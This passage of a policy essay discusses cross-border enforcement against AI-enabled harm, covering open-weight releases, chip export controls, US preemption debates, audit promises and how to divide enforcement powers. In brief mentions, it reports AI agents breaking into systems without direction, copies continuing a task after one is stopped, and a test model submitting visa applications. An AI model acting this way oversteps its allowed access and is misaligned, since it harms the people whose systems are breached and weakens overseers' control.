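Ofcom also found that the Online Safety Act did not clearly cover images made in Grok's separate app, because of how the Act treats chatbots. The EU responded to a similar uncertainty with a new ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material as the ninth banned practice, effective from December 2026. A company breaks this rule if it offers a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Because Grok is embedded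 in a very large platform, the AI Office can enforce the ban itself.

### What happens after the weights are public?

Regulators could press X to change Grok because X still controlled it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so most of the useful precautions have to be taken before release.

The Chinese lab Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, in The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out a lot about hacking without having read about it.

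Removing material may work better when the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without text related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. These models resisted the further training much better than models with safeguards added after the main training. But the models trained without the text could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question.

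Before releasing the weights, a developer can also let outsiders test the model, or offer it as a hosted service for a while to see how people misuse it. A foreign regulator also has the most leverage at this stage, because one company still holds the only copies. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market in an emergency would be much less useful a day after release.

After a model is released, regulators can order local websites and cloud companies to remove it. But if people have downloaded it 100,000 times and officials somehow delete 99% of the copies, anyone with one of the remaining 1,000 can put it back online. Model weights can be copied like any other files, so they could keep spreading as the attack tool ARTEX did after the original copy disappeared from GitHub.

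Moonshot can't recall Kimi the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car. A carmaker can trace most owners and replace the part, but Moonshot has no complete list of people who run Kimi and can't make them install a safer version. Users can also retrain their copies. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Many people would welcome that change, but someone else could use the same method to weaken a model's safeguards.

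Under the EU's ban on "nudification," when people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, including as open source. Requiring a developer to repair copies it can't reach would be pointless. But a developer could then face fewer duties by giving up control, so regulators should expect stronger safeguards at release.

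Regulators can still enforce rules on businesses that use foreign models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The chairs recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A company that wants a government contract would probably comply with such a ban. Criminals running the same models would ignore it, and rules for businesses do little about the automated attacks that increased in autumn 2026.

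### Controlling chips and exports

A government that can't recall a model may still be able to influence whether its developer can build another. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, many of them designed by American companies. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, but Chinese labs could rent them in data centres elsewhere.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The United States can enforce this by acting against the chip seller or refusing future chips to the data centre, without having custody of anyone in Beijing. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation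 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to this computing power.

Chip controls are a blunt way to enforce rules about harmful models. They slow a careful Chinese developer as much as a reckless one, and their main purpose is to protect American security and technological leadership. They also don't stop people from running models whose weights are already public, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

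The developer's own government is better placed to stop a particular release. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface, and it exempts technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get a simpler licence.

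The draft would therefore have little effect on hosted services such as DeepSeek's app. It could affect a Chinese company that wants to run a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, and it might let Chinese officials stop a new open-weight release. But those officials would apply Chinese priorities. A foreign government worried about privacy or sexualised images could ask China to refuse a licence, but China might not agree.

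### Should one country's rules apply to another's developers?

Goldsmith argued that a country may regulate foreign websites to protect its residents from harm, wherever that harm starts. The same argument applies equally to AI models. Exempting foreign companies would also put local companies at a commercial disadvantage, and some of them would move abroad to escape the rules.

One objection is that a developer may have to break one country's law to obey another's. Suppose the European Commission asks a Chinese company for the weights of a restricted model. Depending on the final wording of China's rules, the company might need an export licence to send them. If China refused the licence, the company could be fined in Europe for withholding the weights or punished in China for handing them over. The Commission could reduce the conflict by sending inspectors to test the model on the company's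 own computers, but only if China let them in.

As media groups warned in the Yahoo case, one country's rules can limit what people read elsewhere. Chinese law requires public chatbots to respect the government's political line, and DeepSeek's app has refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings with users in Europe as well. Democracies can also cause such spillover without intending to. X could apply stricter limits on Grok's images in countries where those images were illegal, but removing something from a model's training data for one country alone is much harder, because the developer usually trains a single model for everyone. Orders about what a service shows local users are therefore easier to defend than orders about what goes into a model's training data.

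Companies can also withdraw from a country instead of obeying its rules. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its new image-reading models in Europe, citing the region's unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 barred EU companies and residents from using the image-reading versions directly. This kept the models from law-abiding European businesses, but it could not stop anyone from copying the files. Small countries have less leverage because a developer gives up less by leaving them.

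Companies sometimes withdraw an AI service from a country only briefly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age confirmation step.

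## Which authority should hold which enforcement power?

In the 1920s, insurers kept lists of stolen cars, local police watched for them, and the Bureau made inquiries in other states. Governments could divide the work on AI-enabled harm similarly, but only to the extent that fraud, break-ins and foreign AI models resemble car theft.

### Where the comparison with cars holds

Cars and AI both help offenders get beyond the reach of local police. A thief in St. Louis could drive a stolen car into Illinois before the owner noticed it was gone, and a scammer who clones a son's voice can move his mother's savings through several banks before she thinks to call him. In both cases, the police force with the most reason to investigate has no power in the places where the car or the money has gone.

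Banks and AI developers also hold much of the information now, as insurers did in the 1920s. Insurers had to pay for stolen cars, so they gained from sharing what they knew. But a developer whose agent has broken into a computer may prefer to keep quiet, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Voluntary sharing may be enough for banks that have to refund victims, but developers should be legally required to report.

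A central office is useful in both cases because it can connect events that look minor or unrelated from any one town. In the Noida fraud case, the FBI combined American complaints but left the arrests to Indian police, just as the Bureau often handed car cases back to local authorities.

### Where it breaks down

The United States and Cambodia have no shared legislature that could act as Congress did for Missouri and Illinois when it passed the Dyer Act in a month. Treaties can be slow to take effect, as the UN's cybercrime convention has shown. Governments can still copy the Bureau's practice of helping police elsewhere who want a crime solved, but they have no good substitute for the fugitive law of 1934, which let a federal judge send a suspect back for trial after a governor had refused to.

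Software also differs from cars because anyone can copy it. If police seize a computer with a dangerous model on it, everyone else who downloaded the model still has it. An identification number won't help much either, since thousands of identical copies would share it. Engine immobilisers showed that manufacturers can prevent some crimes more cheaply than police can solve them. That lesson still applies to software, but for open-weight models nearly all of the prevention has to happen before release.

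Police cannot arrest an AI agent, and the threat of prison does not deter it. The company running an agent can switch it off, but another copy may continue the task, so stopping one of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in would have achieved little. The Dyer Act is still a useful model because it punished a person who knew a car was stolen. Courts can punish whoever directs an agent to commit a crime, and legislatures can impose duties on the company that runs it. Investigators will need the agent's logs to get the kind of information they once got by questioning the driver.

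### Five questions for dividing the work

Five questions help to decide who should hold a particular power:

- **Where does the harm fall?** Authorities there have the strongest reason to act.
- **Who has the information?** An authority that learns about a crime late, or only in part, will probably handle it badly.
- **Who can act in time?** This matters a lot for a payment that will disappear in an hour and much less for a trial.
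- **Who can compel?** Someone must be able to search a building, demand a record, make an arrest or collect a fine.
- **Who has to answer for mistakes?** People need a way to challenge a decision, and the public needs a way to change the policy behind it.

Assigning each enforcement power separately makes more sense than looking for one authority that is best at everything, because different bodies are usually suited to different powers. In the German trading fraud, the couple lost their money in Germany, the website supplier had useful evidence, a bank might have stopped a payment, and only local police could search the call centres.

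### Applying the questions to each power

Who should do the **reporting** depends mainly on who has the information. Victims and banks usually learn about a fraud first, and they should be able to report it once, to a national office that passes the report to every police force concerned. When an AI system carries out a break-in that nobody directed, its developer may be the only one that knows.

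The United States is building a reporting system for AI companies. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has put the defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, in charge of it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system should give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

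A warning to the U.S. government does not by itself reach victims abroad, so developers would still need a separate duty to notify those victims and their governments.

**Emergency blocking** depends on speed, and banks, exchanges, cloud hosts and developers are best placed to act quickly. They should be able to hold a payment or suspend an agent on limited evidence, but the block should end if a public authority doesn't confirm it within a few days. Blocking an entire service also affects people who use it lawfully, as happened when Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off Grok. That decision rarely has to be made within the hour, so it should come from a public body whose orders users can challenge in court.

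**Investigation** requires information and the power to compel. Researchers at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute have proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, the taskforce would collect data from police across the country on how criminal groups use AI, and help police use AI to disrupt them. The researchers also want a working group on AI-enabled crime at Europol, the EU's police agency. They also propose using police intelligence to decide how to test models, so that developers can make the models less likely to help criminals.

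Collecting this information in one place is sensible, because each local force sees only part of a gang's work. But victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so a squad that took only crimes labelled as AI would get an odd mix of cases. The taskforce would probably be more useful giving expert help to ordinary fraud and hacking investigators.

A national unit can't search a house abroad, but a joint investigation team can make such a search easier to arrange. The EU's mutual assistance convention of 2000 lets member states set up a team for a particular case and a limited period. In each country where the team works, an officer from that country leads it. If the team needs a search in Germany, its German members can ask their own authorities for one as they would in a domestic case, without a formal request from abroad.

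A team can save a lot of time when one piece of evidence leads to the next. Suppose investigators need four searches in a partner country, each based on the results of the last. If each formal request takes ten months, the searches would take 40 months. If the team's local members can arrange each search in three weeks, all four would take 12 weeks. But a team takes time to set up, so it suits large cases better than small ones. The recent US–UK memorandum offers a looser alternative, with parallel investigations instead of a single team.

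**Prosecution** should normally take place in the country where most of the harm occurred, if that country can get custody of the suspect. Otherwise, the country holding the suspect should hold the trial. For undirected incidents, the developer's home country has the most power over the company's staff and records, but it may have little interest in harm to foreigners. The victim's country should therefore keep its right to bring a case against any part of the company it can reach.

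**Product duties** are rules about how a company must build or run something, such as the European requirement to fit immobilisers in new cars. A government can enforce them if the developer is based in its territory or wants to keep selling there. The EU relies on its market to enforce the AI Act. Smaller countries could accept a larger regulator's test results and save their own staff for problems that particularly affect their residents.

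An enforcement power should be overseen by someone other than the body that used it. A court can decide whether a bank wrongly blocked one customer, but it is less likely to notice that the bank blocks thousands of people for the same bad reason. Finding such patterns takes an inspector, an auditor or a legislative committee with access to the records.

### Should national or state law govern AI developers?

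In the United States, product duties also raise the question of which level of government should write them. Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Senators shortened the period to five years and added exceptions, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill.

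Later drafts combined preemption with federal rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the override would cover state laws on AI development. A Senate draft reported in September went further on safety. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

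By early December neither draft had become law, so the states could still enforce their own rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

#### The case for one national rule

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue for a national framework in an article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. State lawmakers proposed more than 1,200 AI laws in 2025 and passed over 180. Frazier and Thierer say that even a rich developer can't afford to train a model to two different standards, let alone 50, so one state's rule about training could change the model everyone else uses.

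Frazier and Thierer think AI is more like trucking than pork. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa law that banned 65-foot trucks and interfered with a national transport network. In 2023 the Court let California ban pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, partly because farmers could raise some pigs differently for the Californian market. Frazier and Thierer want a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set guidelines for the most advanced models. States would still enforce their consumer protection and civil rights laws.

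Their argument is persuasive about rules on how to train a model, but much weaker about a duty to report break-ins. If New York required a report within 72 hours and California allowed 15 days, a developer could report to both within 72 hours without changing its model. State fraud laws don't raise the problem either, since a scammer has no legitimate national business to protect.

#### The case for state authority

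Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws even where those laws did not conflict with any federal rule. He sees states as testing grounds for new policies and favours "cooperative federalism", in which federal and state governments share the work. One of his examples is Portland, Oregon, which restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public, with some exceptions.

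Portland's rule is a good example of what local governments can do well. It applies to businesses in the city, whose residents can vote to change it, and it needn't affect a shop in Texas. A local rule about what goes into a model's training data would be harder to justify on those grounds, because it could affect people who had no vote on it.

#### What earlier technologies suggest

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) studied how Congress dealt with earlier technologies. They found that Congress had three main reasons for preempting state laws: conflicting laws were dividing a national industry, one state was about to impose its preferences on the others, or the subject needed federal expertise. Congress normally replaced the state laws with a federal rule and seldom took over a whole policy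 area.

Car emissions illustrate the first reason. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, and manufacturers asked for a national standard only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but allowed California to seek a waiver, which left carmakers with at most two standards, as many as they could accept.

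Vermont is an example of the second. It required labels on genetically modified food, although most experts thought the food posed no additional risk. About half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that the case for federal rules was strongest in model development, but that serious conflicts between state laws had not yet appeared. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have required developers to report critical safety incidents, which makes the case for a federal rule somewhat stronger. But the California and New York laws are similar, so they are weak evidence of the chaos that supporters of preemption predicted.

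In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that Congress can't settle the division of power all at once. A few years after the aeroplane was invented, nobody could have decided who should regulate airport noise, because modern airports and jet engines did not exist yet. Congress, courts and local governments worked out an answer over decades. Bullock proposes that Congress override state law only on the subjects a new federal policy covers. If it passed rules on whistleblowers and transparency for advanced models, it could override state rules on those two subjects but leave state laws on self-driving cars in place.

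Congress may act too slowly. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, but Congress did not divide power over its sale between federal and state regulators until 1935, and AI may cause a lot of damage during a similar delay. Bullock also accepts that bad early rules can be hard to undo, which is a reason to act sooner. Still, the Vermont case suggests that Congress can move quickly when it has a specific law to correct, and a narrow statute is easier to amend than a ten-year ban.

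#### What the highway cases decide

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a proposed test for state power that draws heavily on transport cases. Under this test, a state may not close off a national market, take over a subject that needs one national rule, or obstruct a national project such as the highway system.

The test begins with *Buck v. Kuykendall*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1925, the same year it upheld the Dyer Act. Washington State refused to let a man run a bus line to Oregon because it thought the route already had enough service. Justice Louis Brandeis objected that the state was deciding who could use the road rather than how to use it safely. He also faulted it for judging whether interstate travellers needed more competition, and for undermining federal spending on highways. The Court later struck down an Arizona law that penalised railways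 for running passenger trains of more than 14 cars.

These decisions are a reasonable guide to when a state has gone too far in restricting lawful business, but they give little reason to stop a state from prosecuting fraud or suing over a break-in. In 1925, the Court stopped Washington State from closing its roads to an interstate bus and let Congress punish thieves who used such roads, but the states could still prosecute car theft. The Cato Institute's article also presents the test as the start of a research project and acknowledges that a handful of cases does not justify rewriting the law.

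#### One rule, many enforcers

Food labeling law shows one way to separate writing a rule from enforcing it. In the late 1980s, manufacturers wanted a single national rule, while state leaders feared it would be weak and enforced from a distance. Congress wrote tough national rules and let states enforce but not change them.

The same arrangement could work for AI developers. Congress would set one rule requiring them to contain agents during tests and report break-ins, and either the federal government or a state attorney general could sue a company that broke it. Developers would get the uniformity that Frazier and Thierer want. States could act if federal officials did not, though they would lose some of the freedom to experiment that Hung values. Congress could preserve part of that freedom by letting a state apply for permission to set a stricter rule, as the emissions law does.

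### Audits under the White House accord

The federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the monitoring again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

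In December the companies promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. An auditor hired in December may also have to wait a month for the company to set the standards that the auditor is supposed to check.

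The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, which can order changes but has an interest in protecting the company. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that refuses it access to a model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one because a company that can choose and dismiss its auditor may prefer a lenient one. A regulator could reduce that risk by approving a list of auditors, limiting how long each may serve the same company, and repeating some of the checks itself.

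The promises might have some legal force even without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, could treat a false claim about an audit as deceptive. It would have a harder time punishing a company for a superficial audit.

The accord also gives foreign victims no right to see an audit, and it does not cover companies that did not sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers. It gives enforcers useful information only if auditors must report serious problems to a public authority.

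### Dividing powers in the three AI cases

The table applies the five questions to fraud, break-ins and foreign models. Its entries are judgments about who is best placed to act, and putting many of them into practice would require new laws or agreements.

| Power | Fraud from abroad | Break-in by an agent | Model from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Victims and banks tell one national office, which alerts local and foreign police | The developer or victim tells both governments; the developer also tells the victim | The developer tells regulators where it offers the model |
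| Emergency blocking | Banks, exchanges and platforms, for a short period | The company running or hosting the agent | The developer or local host; a public body for an entire service |
| Investigation | A national unit, with a joint team for large cases | Police for directed misuse; the developer's home regulator for an undirected incident, sharing evidence with the victim's country | The regulator where people use the model |
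| Prosecution or civil penalties | The country with most of the losses if it can get custody, otherwise the one holding the suspect | The same for directed misuse; either country for a developer's breach of duty | The regulator where people use the model, against the developer or local firms |
| Product duties | National regulators of banks, platforms and phone companies | The developer's home government, plus large markets | National or regional regulators, before release if the weights will be public |
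| Oversight | Courts and an independent complaints body | Courts, outside auditors and legislators in both countries | Courts, and regulators' published decisions |

Local police would still interview victims, visit people who let scammers use their accounts and arrest suspects who live nearby, even though they do not appear in most of the boxes. A national office might notice that 40 thefts involve one bank account, but it would often need a local officer to visit the account's owner.

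The power to investigate undirected break-ins is the hardest to assign. In the Medicare case, the harm occurred in Australia, but the staff, logs and computers belonged to an American company. An American regulator could obtain the evidence more easily, but it might care more about American victims. Sharing evidence would let Australia check the American findings and bring its own case if it disagreed.

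### Testing the allocation against objections

#### Overcentralised policing

A national office could repeat the Bureau's mistake of filling its statistics with easy cases. It would also hold a lot of information about people who had committed no crime, and could gradually use it for other purposes. Leaving prosecution to local authorities where possible would limit the office's power, but it could still choose which cases those authorities hear about.

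Lawmakers could attach a sunset clause to an enforcement power, so that it expires unless they vote to renew it. For example, a taskforce's access to shared data might end after five years. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have limited preemption to three years. But if a reporting duty lapsed because Congress was too busy to renew it, developers could stop telling victims about break-ins. Sunset clauses therefore suit exceptional police powers and experiments with preemption better than basic duties to warn people.

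Legislators also need evidence to decide whether to renew a power. If one unit convicts 300 people who lent their bank accounts to scammers and another convicts ten people who ran the scams, the first looks 30 times as productive when judged by convictions alone. Police should therefore publish whom they convicted, how much money victims got back, how long cases took, and what happened to the cases they declined. They can leave out details that would help suspects.

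#### Duplicated cases

Several authorities may investigate the same incident. After the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI faced inquiries from the Federal Trade Commission, several states and the European Commission, which might all want some of the same documents. Answering similar questions from each authority leaves a company less time to fix the problem, and witnesses may have to repeat their accounts.

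The authorities could name one of themselves to collect the evidence and share it with the others, each of which would still decide whether to bring a case. A deadline would keep this lead authority from holding up the others. Some overlap is worth its drawbacks because it raises the chance that at least one authority acts. If one country has a 60% chance of acting on a serious case, another has a 50% chance, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 80%. The benefit is smaller if both would drop the case for the same reason, such as weak evidence.

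#### Weak local capacity

Giving an authority an enforcement power does little good if it has no staff who can use it. A small country may have the right to investigate a foreign model but nobody able to test it. Even in Britain, Lancaster University says police lack the tools to deal effectively with AI-enabled crime.

Some expertise is too expensive for every country to develop. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite nuclear power, where the American federal regulator keeps inspectors at the plants. A similar body could place inspectors inside AI companies, as an Australian parliamentary inquiry has suggested, and share their findings with countries that can't afford their own inspectors.

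Local police need practical help more than advanced laboratories, such as a colleague who can trace cryptocurrency or a quick way to preserve a foreign record. Wealthy countries would themselves benefit from funding some of this help abroad, since many of the suspects who defraud their residents are abroad. But local police who receive the money may focus on foreign victims and neglect crimes in their own towns. Publishing who paid for an investigation and whose losses it concerned would at least make such a shift visible.

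#### Private firms acting without review

If banks and platforms have the power to block people, a government could quietly ask a company to do something that a court would forbid officials to do themselves. The company might agree to avoid trouble, and the customer might never learn that the state had asked. Companies should have to record official requests and tell the customer about them once doing so would no longer harm an investigation.

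Appeals will catch only some of a company's mistakes. Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 accounts, 400 customers appeal and 200 of them win. The bank could say it had reversed only 2% of its blocks. But if an independent reviewer checked a random sample of 500 blocked accounts and found 50 mistakes, the true error rate would be about 10%, or about 1,000 accounts. Many of the wrongly blocked customers who didn't appeal may have been too poor, confused or frightened to do so. A regulator should publish the results of such checks alongside the number of successful appeals, and make the bank restore the accounts it wrongly blocked.
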